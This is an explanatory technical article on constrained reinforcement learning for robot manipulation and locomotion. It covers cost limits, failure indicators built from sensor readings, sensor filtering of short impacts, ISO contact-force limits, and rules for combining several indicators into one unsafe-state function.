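# Unsafe-state functions in constrained reinforcement learning for robots

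## What constrained reinforcement learning asks of a robot

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a numerical reward scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to make high scores more common. In constrained reinforcement learning, the controller should still earn as much reward as it can, but there is a limit on how often certain unwanted events may happen on average. A separate signal counts these events. For a robot, they are mostly physical, such as too much force on a part, a joint driven into its mechanical stop, or a collision. An unsafe-state function combines several of them into one number per moment, which shows whether the robot is unsafe, or how badly.

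### A peg, a hole and three ways to fail

A robot arm learning to push a peg into a hole can fail by pressing too hard, by running a joint to the end of its travel, or by moving its hand out of the workspace reserved for the job.

Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026), in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, studied a closely related task. Their simulated peg has about half a millimetre of clearance and breaks when the force on it exceeds 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The learned controller issues 15 commands a second, up to 150 per attempt, so an attempt lasts at most ten seconds. The peg example uses these numbers. Brown and colleagues end an attempt when the peg breaks, but the example lets it continue after a failure so that one can count how many time steps the failure lasts.

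The *state* is the full physical situation at one time step, including the positions and velocities of the arm, peg and hole and the forces between them. A real robot has only noisy estimates of some of these quantities. An *action* is one command, such as a target position for the hand, which a faster low-level controller turns into joint torques. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that training has to find for mapping the robot's observations to a probability distribution over actions. In current work, it is nearly always a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success or the last time step. The *reward* is a number for each time step. In the work of Brown and colleagues, it grows as the peg nears the hole, engages with it and slides in.

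Training aims at the *expected return*, the average over many episodes of the summed reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) explain why a policy has to learn to limit contact force during slanted insertions, where excess force can jam the peg or damage the workpiece. Their software can keep the controller's gain (roughly, how stiffly the arm pursues its target) exactly within a permitted range, because the gain is a setting. It can't simply forbid contact forces above 10 newtons, because the force depends on alignment,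 friction and the contact itself as well as on the command. In simulation, an average of 85.8% of their insertions succeeded without exceeding the force limit. He and Deng say they tested compliance with that limit but did not guarantee it.

### Costs and limits

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is the usual mathematical form for such a task. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever route led there.) Besides its reward, each time step now yields one or more *costs* c₁, c₂ and so on, and a person sets a *limit* dᵢ for each. The task is to

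maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i,

where Cᵢ(π) is the expected sum of cost i over an episode, computed just as the return is computed from rewards. A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called this framework the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, still state the problem this way, with a separate discount factor for the costs.

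For the peg, each of the three failures can have a cost of 1 at every time step when it is present and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a limit of d = 3 on the force cost allows an average of three time steps (a fifth of a second) above 10 newtons per episode. As a share of time steps, the same limit is D = 3/150 = 2%. Because the limit applies to the average, one episode with 30 bad time steps and nine episodes with none together satisfy it. A designer can keep three costs with three limits or merge the failures into a single unsafe-state function with one limit.

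With discounting, unsafe time steps count less toward a limit the later they occur. At γ = 0.99, three time steps of excess force at the start of an episode add 2.97 to the discounted total, while the same three at the end add about 0.68, even though they damage the peg just as much. For short tasks, an undiscounted count is easier to interpret, and the framework permits it.

The return and the costs both depend on one underlying quantity, the *occupancy measure*. In words, it is the share of its time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later time steps weighted less:

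x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. An episode that ends counts as moving to a resting state with no reward and no cost. Given x, the expected cost is the sum of each share times the cost of its state and action, divided by 1 − γ. If a policy spends 2% of its discounted time above 10 newtons and γ = 0.99, its force cost is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.

That last division is easy to forget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines x with the factor 1 − γ but then equates the return and the costs with the plain sums, without dividing. The omission is harmless if one rescales the limits to match. Otherwise, a limit of 2 on a cost that is always 0 or 1 can never bind, because shares of time cannot add up to more than 1.

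### Where the framework came from

Later authors cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes for the framework, though the book had little to do with robots. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and the contents include the control of a queue with one server. The book already covers occupancy measures and the linear programs built on them.

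Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, mark some states as *error states*, which end the episode, and define risk as the probability that a policy reaches one. The policy should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its risk at or below a threshold ω. (Geibel had proposed much the same for "fatal states" in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*.) To fit this into a CMDP, they add a cost of 1 that the system incurs once, when it moves from an error state to a final resting state. The total cost of an episode is therefore either 0 or 1, and the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of reaching an error state. They tested the method on a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where levels and concentrations had to stay within set intervals.

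In the peg example, by contrast, episodes continue after a failure, so a single episode can contribute many units of cost. The expected sum is therefore a number of time steps rather than a probability.

### A penalty sets a price, a limit sets an amount

Designers can also build safety into the reward, which is the older and simpler method. They subtract a fixed penalty w from the reward at every unsafe time step and train as usual. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports that most constrained work in robot locomotion chooses its penalty weights by hand or by search, then keeps them fixed throughout training.

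A fixed penalty is an exchange rate between success and failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insertion earns 10 points and that training could arrive at any of three policies for the peg:

| Policy | Insertions per 100 episodes | Unsafe time steps per episode | Average score, w = 0.2 | Average score, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 80 | 1 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Moderate | 85 | 3 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
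| Firm | 95 | 6 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

The firm policy scores best at w = 0.2, and the gentle one at w = 0.4. If someone doubles the reward for an insertion to 20 points, perhaps to speed up learning, the firm policy scores best at w = 0.4 too, and the robot presses too hard six times as often even though the safety term is unchanged. A limit of three unsafe time steps rules out the firm policy regardless of the reward for an insertion.

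Of the three policies, the moderate one is the best that meets the limit, but no value of w gives it the highest score. The firm policy scores highest when w is below 0.3, and the gentle policy does when w is above 0.3. A robot that chose between these two at random before each episode, using the firm policy with probability 0.4 and the gentle one with probability 0.6, would do slightly better than the moderate policy, with 86 insertions at the same average of three unsafe steps. A fixed penalty cannot select that mixture either, since at w = 0.3 every mixture of gentle and firm scores the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a constrained problem whose best policy no weighted sum of rewards can produce.

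Even where a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot compute the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the robot from learning anything, since an arm can avoid pressing too hard on a fixture by never touching it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) states that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) reproduce a search for the penalty that leaves half of a neural network's parameters at zero. The search took seven full training runs, where a constrained method can need only one. That network was a classifier, so the count is little guide to the number of runs a robot would need, but a robot designer who searches for a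 weight also has to repeat whole training runs.

This also has a moral side. Geibel and Wysotzki imagine a chemical plant that may explode if the pressure rises too far. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include the explosion in that return when human lives are at stake. They add that a large negative reward would probably steer the policy away from an explosion, but the operator would still not know how likely one was. Ramirez and colleagues make a related point about accountability. Others can see and contest a decision to raise a limit from three unsafe steps to six, but they can mistake lowering a penalty from 0.4 to 0.2 for routine tuning.

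Ray and colleagues argue for constraints only where a requirement is not negotiable, and they accept penalties for preferences. In the peg task, penalties could cover smooth motion or low energy use. They also take up a more serious worry, that a person still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong. If the costs for the peg task leave out the elbow, the robot may strike the table with its elbow in every episode and stay within every limit. They reply that separate costs at least carry over between tasks, since a cost for striking a person remains valid whatever the robot is building. That seems right for joint stops too, but less so for force, because the tolerable amount depends on the part.

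Many CMDP algorithms use an internal penalty, called a multiplier, which they adjust during training to bring the policy to the constraint limit.

### Safe after training, or during it

The limits in a CMDP define which policies are acceptable, but they do not specify how a learner should behave while it searches for one. A learner that has never encountered a force limit will usually exceed it many times before learning to stay within it.

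In simulation this hardly matters, since a simulated peg costs nothing. Brown and colleagues trained each policy for three million time steps across 256 parallel simulated workcells. At 15 commands a second, one real arm would need about 56 hours of uninterrupted work and a supply of pegs to get the same experience. Ray and colleagues expected that the difficulty of simulating people and complex systems would push training into the real world. That has happened only in part for robots, and Tangri and Calliess still describe simulation as the preferred place to train because it is cheap and nobody gets hurt. When all training happens in simulation, only the finished policy has to be safe.

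But a policy that meets its limit in simulation can exceed it on the real machine, where friction, for example, may be higher than in the simulator. Tangri and Calliess propose checking a new policy before it runs on the real system. They take recordings of an older policy that already works safely there, reweight them by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, and compute an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost. They deploy the new policy only if this bound is within the limit. The method needs a safe older policy, which may not exist for a new peg task.

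For robots that learn on the hardware, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an established approach of using CMDPs or a protective filter that blocks hazardous actions. A CMDP alone is weak protection during learning. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* mentions a four-legged robot that reduced its tilt errors during constrained training but still violated its constraints while exploring. Researchers who need safety from the first trial often choose a stricter requirement, that the cost stay below a threshold at every time step with probability 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, associate this requirement with planetary exploration and medical treatment.

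## Turning sensor readings into failure indicators

Each cost in the peg example begins as a reading, such as 12.4 newtons at the wrist or 141 degrees at the elbow. The 0-or-1 signal for one named failure is a *failure indicator*, written u_i. To build one, a designer chooses a physical quantity, sets a threshold for it and decides how to filter the raw readings. At every time step the software then compares the filtered value with the threshold and outputs 0 or 1. For excessive force on the peg, this gives

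u_force(t) = 1 if F(t) > 10 N, and 0 otherwise,

where F(t) is the contact force during time step t.

The number of failures counted also depends on how the force F is defined. F could be the magnitude of the total force or its largest component along any one axis. A push of 8 N sideways and 8 N downward stays within a 10 N limit on each axis, but the total force of 11.3 N exceeds it.

### Quantities and thresholds

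| Failure | Quantity to compare | Usual source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive force | Contact force at the wrist, fingertip or foot | Strength of the part; ISO limits where people are nearby |
| Joint near its stop | Joint angle | Robot description file |
| Excessive joint speed | Joint velocity | Robot description file or motor data sheet |
| Excessive torque | Joint torque, measured or commanded | Robot description file or motor data sheet |
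| Unwanted body contact | Contact on any part other than the feet or tool | Often none, since any contact counts |
| Workspace exit | Hand position, computed from the joint angles | Layout of the task |

A robot description file lists a robot's rigid parts and joints, usually with the range, top speed and maximum torque of each joint. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, and their software read the speed and torque thresholds from these files. For the hips of the two-legged robot, Atlas, they chose the permitted angles by hand after watching videos of it walking, because they did not want it to spread its legs too far. A hip may leave that range while still far from its mechanical stop, in which case the indicator registers an ugly gait rather than damage. A designer should distinguish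 between the two when deciding how strict the limit has to be.

Motor data sheets often give two torque limits, a continuous one that the motor can sustain without overheating and a higher peak for short bursts. An indicator that compares each reading with the peak torque will not detect a motor that slowly overheats. A second indicator that uses torque averaged over several seconds can detect this.

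The threshold for a workpiece should come from tests of what breaks it. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out that a short impact at first contact and a sustained force afterwards can both do damage. They recommend bounds on the force, on how fast it changes and on the impulse (force added up over time). The 10 N limit for the peg bounds only the force.

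In simulation, unwanted body contact is the easiest failure to detect, because the simulator computes which surfaces touch. Kim and colleagues use an indicator that equals 1 when the trunk, hip or thigh touches the ground or the robot hits itself. Few real robots have touch sensors on all those surfaces.

Detecting when the arm leaves its workspace requires no extra sensor, because the joint angles and segment lengths determine the hand's position. Checking only the hand can miss the elbow swinging outside the permitted box, so a careful designer checks several points along the arm.

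### Force limits for contact with people

Where people work beside a robot, the force threshold depends on what the human body can tolerate. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), ISO has since absorbed the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for industrial robot applications. The standard now requires force limiting in applications that rely on it to protect people, but the table of body regions is in an annex that only gives guidance.

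ISO (2016) still lists the older specification as current, though due for revision, and ISO (2025) describes the new standard as complementing it. For a new design, the 2025 edition is the safer starting point, partly for legal reasons. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that, since 7 September 2026, compliance with the 2025 edition has given a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers in the EU's Machinery Directive. This arrangement is short-lived because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) repeals the underlying list of standards from 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the directive.

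The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part, from transient contact, in which the person can recoil. It also has separate limits for force and for pressure. IBF Solutions notes that pressure matters most for sharp edges and force for broad surfaces such as a padded arm. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives the relation between them:

F_max = A × p_max,

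where A is the contact area and p_max the highest permitted pressure. With an invented pressure limit of 100 newtons per square centimetre, a flat face of one square centimetre may press with 100 N, but an edge a tenth that size may press with only 10 N. Fitting a different gripper can therefore change the right threshold while the robot and its policy stay the same.

A force sensor at the robot's wrist does not measure the contact area or show whether the robot is touching a shoulder or a face. Without that information, the cautious choice is to use the lowest threshold across all body parts within reach and all edges that could strike them.

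The evidence for these limits is imperfect. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German statutory accident insurers, describes a project with the University of Mainz that mapped pain thresholds by slowly pressing a small plunger against people. Slow pressing models trapping reasonably well, but it models a blow less well. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* cites later studies that used controlled impacts and reported how thresholds vary statistically.

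Satisfying a CMDP's constraint is not evidence that a robot complies with the ISO standard, even if the constraint uses a well-chosen threshold from it. The standard's limits are meant to prevent injury in each contact, but a CMDP with D = 2% lets the robot exceed them on one time step in fifty. The standard also excludes household robots, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public, though their designers may still borrow its thresholds.

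### Short impacts and slow policies

A policy that acts at 50 Hz issues one command every 20 milliseconds. When a hard fingertip strikes metal, the force can rise and fall within a few milliseconds, so the whole impact may occur between two commands.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 30 N and a sensor gives one reading per millisecond. Eight milliseconds into a control step, the finger strikes a fixture. The force rises smoothly to 60 N and is back at zero four milliseconds later. Of the 20 readings in that step, three are above the threshold, at about 42, 60 and 42 N, and the rest are zero. The indicator's output depends on how the software reduces these 20 readings to one number:

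| Value kept for the control step | Force | Indicator at 30 N |
|---|---|---|
| Last reading | 0 N | 0 |
| Average of all 20 readings | 7 N | 0 |
| Peak after a 10 Hz low-pass filter | about 8 N | 0 |
| Peak after a 100 Hz low-pass filter | about 40 N | 1 |
| Peak of the raw readings | 60 N | 1 |

A low-pass filter smooths a signal by suppressing changes faster than its cutoff frequency. A 10 Hz filter is useful for measuring a steady push, but it reduces the peak of this impact from twice the threshold to about a quarter of the threshold. Taking the peak after filtering does not help, because the filtered peak is already below the threshold.

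Using a single unfiltered reading per step is hardly better. The force stays above 30 N for about 2.7 milliseconds, so if impacts happen at random moments, one reading every 20 milliseconds detects about 13% of them. At the peg task's rate of 15 commands a second, one reading per command detects 4%. A training run's measured unsafe rate could therefore be low because the software missed most of the impacts.

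Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, trained an industrial arm to fit rings and pegs. Their policy ran at 20 Hz above a 500 Hz force controller, and they smoothed the sensor signal with a low-pass filter. Their published algorithm reads the force and checks it against the limit once per policy step. That check alone could miss a four-millisecond impact. The force controller runs 25 cycles per policy step, and checking the largest force from those cycles would catch many more short impacts.

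Keeping the raw peak also has a drawback, because a single noisy reading can set the indicator to 1. Suppose the true force is a harmless, steady 25 N and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 2 N. Each reading then has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 30 N. With 20 independent readings per control step, the chance that at least one exceeds 30 N is about 12%, so the indicator would wrongly mark roughly one in eight control steps as unsafe.

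Requiring two consecutive readings above the threshold reduces these false alarms to fewer than one step in a thousand and still catches the 60 N impact. It would miss an impact that stayed above 30 N for less than a millisecond. The 100 Hz filter is another workable compromise. In either case, the designer has to determine the shortest impact that can do harm and choose a filter that lets it through.

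Peak force is easy to record in simulation because the force is available after every internal physics step. But the simulated peak depends on the simulator's contact softness and the length of those steps. Comparing simulated peaks with those from a few strikes on a real fixture is a sensible check before relying on a threshold for short peaks.

### When the action or the next state matters

A failure indicator may depend only on the current state, such as whether a joint is too close to its stop, or also on the action, such as whether a commanded torque is too high. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues use two checks of the second kind. Before the arm moves, their software tests whether it can reach the requested hand position and whether getting there within one step would exceed a joint's speed limit. If a command fails either test, the arm stays where it is for that step.

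The force check works differently because a collision can't be measured before it happens. The episode ends when the force exceeds the limit, which stops the robot from continuing but doesn't prevent the first impact. On the real ring task, the two policies tested averaged 34 and 45 such collisions per training session.

An impact depends on what the action leads to, and so on the next state. Kim and colleagues accordingly write their costs as functions of the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The occupancy measure covers only states and actions, but one can average over what might happen next:

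c(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a, s′),

with the sum running over all possible next states. If a command has a 20% chance of causing a hard impact, its cost is 0.2. The expected total stays the same, and so does the meaning of the limit.

An impact that begins and ends within a control step may leave the arm's final position and velocity almost unchanged, so s′ would contain no sign of it. The software has to store the peak force and include it in the next state.

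### What the policy has to observe

Even an indicator that detects a failure perfectly can be of little use if the policy cannot anticipate the failure. For example, the peg might rest lightly on the rim of the hole in one episode and be jammed there with 9 N of force in another, at nearly the same joint angles. Moving the hand down another millimetre may be harmless in the first case and break the peg in the second. A policy that receives only the joint angles has to treat both cases alike, so it can stay within a strict force limit only by moving cautiously in both.

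Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues include the contact force in the observations, along with the robot hand's velocity and its distance from the goal. Recent history can partly replace a force sensor. Kim and colleagues give their legged robots the joint velocities and the gaps between commanded and actual joint angles from 20, 40 and 60 milliseconds earlier. The joint controllers behave somewhat like springs, so a large gap suggests that a leg is pushing hard against something.

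During training, the cost can depend on information that the final policy will not have. Kim and colleagues train a "teacher" policy that also receives data available only in simulation, including ground friction, contacts on the body and the impulse at each foot. They then train a "student" to imitate the teacher's actions using only the history of readings available on a real robot.

This arrangement makes some failures hard to count outside the simulator. Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking by their robot Raibo and found costs of 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for joint torque, all well within the limit of 0.025. They checked these three because the robot's sensors measure them directly. Body contact had the same limit, but they could not tell from the recording whether the robot stayed within it.

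### Binary indicators and graded margins

A binary indicator with a threshold of 30 N is 1 for both a 31 N contact and a 300 N contact, although the first may leave a faint mark and the second may wreck the gripper. A *margin*, which is the reading minus the threshold, distinguishes the two. It is 1 N for the first contact, 270 N for the second, and negative for any reading below 30 N.

The choice of cost function strongly affects what a limit allows. With a force threshold of 30 N and a limit of d = 3, a binary indicator permits three contacts of 300 N in every episode, if each lasts one time step. If the cost is instead the number of newtons above the threshold, the same limit permits one such contact every 90 episodes, or three contacts of 31 N in every episode.

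Graded costs can also make learning easier. Suppose a robot early in training always strikes the fixture at about 200 N, then slows down enough to strike it at 150 N. The binary cost stays the same, so it alone provides no signal to keep slowing down. A graded cost reflects the improvement by falling from 170 to 120.

The designer must set negative margins to zero before using them as costs. Otherwise, safe time steps could offset unsafe ones in the total. A hundred time steps at 20 N would contribute −1,000, more than enough to cancel three contacts of 300 N, which contribute 270 each.

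Binary indicators have a clear unit, the time step, so a limit of 2% means the same for force as for joint angle. A sum of excess newtons is harder to interpret, and adding it to excess degrees requires deciding how many newtons one degree is worth. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026), a set of simulated safety tasks, uses binary costs for speeding and leaving the permitted region but a graded cost for rising too high.

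Kim and colleagues use binary indicators for conditions that should hold at every time step. For foot slip, they instead limit the average sliding speed, because some sliding is unavoidable on a slippery surface and a binary indicator would count any slip as a failure.

Two binary indicators can often replace a margin. One might flag contact forces above 30 N, with a limit of 2% of time steps, and the other forces above 100 N, with a limit of 0.01%. Both limits are still easy to explain, and a contact of 300 N no longer counts the same as one of 31 N. But the 0.01% limit is harder to verify, because a robot exactly at that limit would exceed 100 N in only one time step, on average, in a test of 10,000.

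### Buffers inside the true limit

If pressing harder helps the peg go in and the force cost stays at zero up to 30 N, training tends to produce a policy that presses with about 29 N. When Kim and colleagues trained Raibo with an algorithm that ignores a cost once it is within its limit, the robot's feet slid at an average of 0.2 metres per second, exactly the permitted maximum. With their own algorithm, which discourages the policy from getting close to a limit, the average was 0.15 metres per second.

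Working close to a threshold is risky when the real robot varies more than the simulated one. Suppose the force may exceed 30 N in at most 2% of time steps, and its standard deviation in simulation is 0.5 N. A policy that presses with an average of 29 N roughly meets this limit. If the standard deviation on the real robot is 2 N, the same policy exceeds 30 N in about 30% of time steps, even if the average force stays at 29 N.

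A *safety buffer* sets the training threshold below the actual limit. With a training threshold of 27 N, the policy in this example would settle at about 26 N, and the real robot would exceed 30 N on only about 2% of time steps. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues set their own limits well inside those of their robot arm because its built-in emergency stop interrupts the whole training session until a person resets it.

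The size of a buffer also depends on how quickly the force can rise before the robot responds. If a soft part adds 5 N per millimetre and the hand advances at 20 millimetres per second, the force grows by 100 N per second. A 30-millisecond delay for filtering and the next command then adds 3 N, which a buffer can absorb. Against a stiff metal fixture that adds 100 N per millimetre, the same delay adds 60 N, twice the limit. No buffer can make up for that, so the robot has to approach more slowly. At one millimetre per second, the delay adds 3 N.

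If a buffer lowers the force threshold to 27 N, a peg that needs 28 N to slide in will never go in. The policy also still has an incentive to work just below the threshold. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues weaken that incentive with a reward term that falls steadily as the contact force approaches its limit, so pressing more gently earns more reward even when the force is well within the limit.

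## Combining several indicators into one function

An unsafe-state function U combines all the indicators or margins for one time step into a single number. The combination rule matters as much as the thresholds, because two rules can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

A ten-step episode of the peg task, with invented readings, shows how much the rules differ. The force limit is 10 N, and one joint may turn up to 2 radians (about 115 degrees) from its middle position. The contact force is 11, 15 and 12 N at steps 4, 5 and 6. The joint reaches 2.10 radians at step 6 and 2.04 at step 7. Every other reading is within its limit. Dividing each excess by its limit gives *relative excesses* of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 for the force and 0.05 and 0.02 for the joint.

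| Rule | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Episode total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted sum (force 1, joint 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Average of the two indicators | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Largest relative excess | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Sum of relative excesses | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Episode flag | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

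A policy whose episodes all looked like this would violate a limit of d = 3 under the first three rules and satisfy it under the other four. A limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced the cost.

### Union

The *union* equals 1 when at least one failure is present:

U = 1 − (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)…(1 − uₙ) = max(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Each factor 1 − uᵢ is 1 when failure i is absent, so the product is 1 only when every failure is absent. If the indicators are always 0 or 1, one minus this product equals the largest indicator.

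The union of the indicators counts unsafe time steps. If its limit is D = 2%, the robot may be unsafe, for any reason, on at most 2% of time steps, so no single type of failure can exceed 2%. Redundant indicators don't inflate the count. When an arm strikes a table, the indicators for wrist force, joint torque and body contact may all switch to 1 at once, but the union still counts one unsafe time step.

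But the union also adds no cost for a second failure that happens during the first. At step 6 of the example, the force is already too high, so the joint can pass its limit without increasing the cost. Three steps of excess force followed by three steps past the joint limit have a total cost of 6, while the same two failures at the same time have a total cost of 3. If running into a joint stop is more harmful when the arm is also pressing hard, the union gives the worse behaviour a lower cost.

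Safety Gym, the set of simulated navigation tasks that Ray and colleagues released with their paper, offers both a union and a sum. Its robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding forbidden floor areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. At every time step the software returns a separate cost for each of these that the designer has chosen to constrain, along with a combined cost, which is either the sum of the separate costs or a binary indicator of whether any of them is nonzero. Ray and colleagues used the binary form with a single limit in their experiments. A robot already inside a forbidden area can therefore knock over a vase without raising its combined cost for that time step. The separate costs remain available, so a designer can still see which kind of failure a trained robot commits most.

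The two formulas for the union give the same result when the inputs are zeros and ones, but not when they are probabilities. Suppose a command has a 20% chance of causing a hard impact and a 10% chance of driving a joint past its limit. The product formula gives 28%, which is right only if the two events are independent. The maximum gives 20%, which is right only if every joint violation coincides with an impact. If the two never happen together, the true figure is 30%. Computing U from what happened at each time step and averaging afterwards avoids this problem.

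### Sums and severity weights

The plain *sum*, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, counts every failure, so the second failure at step 6 now increases the value. The sum is never smaller than the union, so any policy that keeps the sum within a limit also keeps the union within it.

Unlike the union, the sum depends on how the designer divides unsafe conditions into indicators. If someone replaces one indicator for excess force with three, one for each axis, a diagonal push can add 3 to the sum instead of 1, even though the robot behaves the same way. In Safety Gym, the robot can incur a cost for touching a vase and for moving it. If a designer records these as two costs, a bump that moves the vase counts twice in the sum but only once in the union.

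A *weighted sum*, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, can give some failures more weight than others. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated piano-playing tasks for robot hands, uses this form whenever a task has several safety costs.

Weights are easier to choose if one starts from tolerable amounts. For each failure, the designer decides how many time steps per episode would be acceptable if it were the only failure, and calls that number nᵢ. Setting wᵢ = d / nᵢ then makes each failure use up the whole limit at exactly that amount. Suppose the limit is d = 3 and the designer would accept three steps of excess force, 15 steps past the joint limit, or three elbow strikes per 100 episodes, each lasting one time step. The weights are then 1, 0.2 and 100. Dividing the constraint by d shows how the failures share the limit:

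N₁/n₁ + N₂/n₂ + … + Nₙ/nₙ ≤ 1,

where Nᵢ is the expected number of time steps with failure i. A policy that averages two steps of excess force has used two thirds of its allowance. The remaining third is enough for five steps past the joint limit or for one elbow strike per 100 episodes.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all the weights and the limit changes nothing. The weights work like the penalty weights in a reward, except that they trade one kind of harm for another. Here the designer has made one elbow strike equal to 100 steps of excess force, and training will trade one for the other if that helps the peg go in. Separate limits rule out such trades, so they can lead to a different best policy.

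Large weights on rare failures also make the cost harder to estimate. If an elbow strike has a weight of 100 and happens in one episode out of 100, the true average cost from strikes is 1 per episode. About 60% of training batches of 50 episodes would contain no strikes, so their measured cost would be 0. In the other batches, the measured average would be at least 2. An algorithm that reacts to every batch would alternate between treating the robot as perfectly safe and treating it as at least twice as dangerous as it is.

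### Averaging over joints

A four-legged walking robot usually has 12 joints, and a designer may not want a separate joint-angle cost for each. Averaging the 12 indicators seems a natural compromise. The average stays between 0 and 1, and it reflects partial improvement, which the union does not. If training reduces the number of joints out of range from five to three, the average falls from 5/12 to 3/12, whereas the union stays at 1.

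The average also permits something the designer probably didn't intend. Kim and colleagues charge 1/12 for each joint that is out of range, and their limit of 0.025 applies to the resulting average. That looks like a rule that joints may be out of range 2.5% of the time. But if 11 joints behave perfectly, the twelfth can be out of range for

12 × 0.025 = 0.30,

or 30% of all time steps. A knee that spends nearly a third of its life beyond its permitted range would satisfy the constraint.

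If the average cost over n joints is c, the share of time steps with at least one joint out of range lies between c and nc. It equals c if all the joints are out of range at the same time steps, and nc if no two are out of range at once. In the outdoor recording of Raibo, the average joint-angle cost was 0.007 over about 25 minutes. From that average, we can tell only that the robot had at least one joint out of range for a total of somewhere between ten seconds and two minutes.

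Reducing the limit to 0.025/12, or about 0.002, guarantees that no joint is out of range more than 2.5% of the time. This is strict because the out-of-range times of all 12 joints must then add up to no more than 2.5%. A union over the joints gives the same guarantee for each joint and is less strict when several leave their ranges together. If the concern is wear on one particular joint, that joint needs its own indicator.

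Averages suit quantities where the proportion matters. Kim and colleagues also average over legs when they compare each foot's contact with the planned gait, because a robot that mistimes one foot is walking better than one that mistimes all four. OmniPiano lets designers choose among three costs. "Event" records whether a violation occurred, "Fraction" records the proportion of joints or other monitored parts in violation, and "Excess" records how far the readings lie beyond their thresholds.

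### Largest margin, and the trouble with units

Margins carry information about severity that indicators lack, so a designer may want to combine them directly. The *largest normalised margin* is

M = max(m₁/s₁, m₂/s₂, …, mₙ/sₙ),

where mᵢ is the margin for failure i and sᵢ is a scale that removes its unit. If M is positive, at least one reading is beyond its threshold. If M is zero or negative, none is. The sign of M therefore gives the union, and its size shows how serious the worst violation is. As with a single margin, negative values of M have to become zero before M can serve as a cost.

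Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, classify states this way without computing M. They keep one safety value for each requirement, such as one for each obstacle, and count a state as safe only if every value is zero or below. They also require safety at every step over a chosen horizon, with high probability. They point out that this requirement doesn't add up over time as the costs in a CMDP do.

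Without the scales sᵢ, the combined value depends on the choice of units. In the ten-step example, the force exceeds its limit by 1, 5 and 2 N, a total of 8, and the joint exceeds its limit by 0.10 and 0.04 radians, a total of 0.14. The sum is 8.14, almost all of it from the force. If a programmer switches the joint angles to degrees, the joint's excess becomes 8.0 and the sum rises to 16.0, although the robot has made the same movements. Taking the maximum has the same problem. At step 6, the force has the larger raw margin if angles are in radians (2 against 0.10), but the joint has the larger one if they are in degrees (5.7 against 2).

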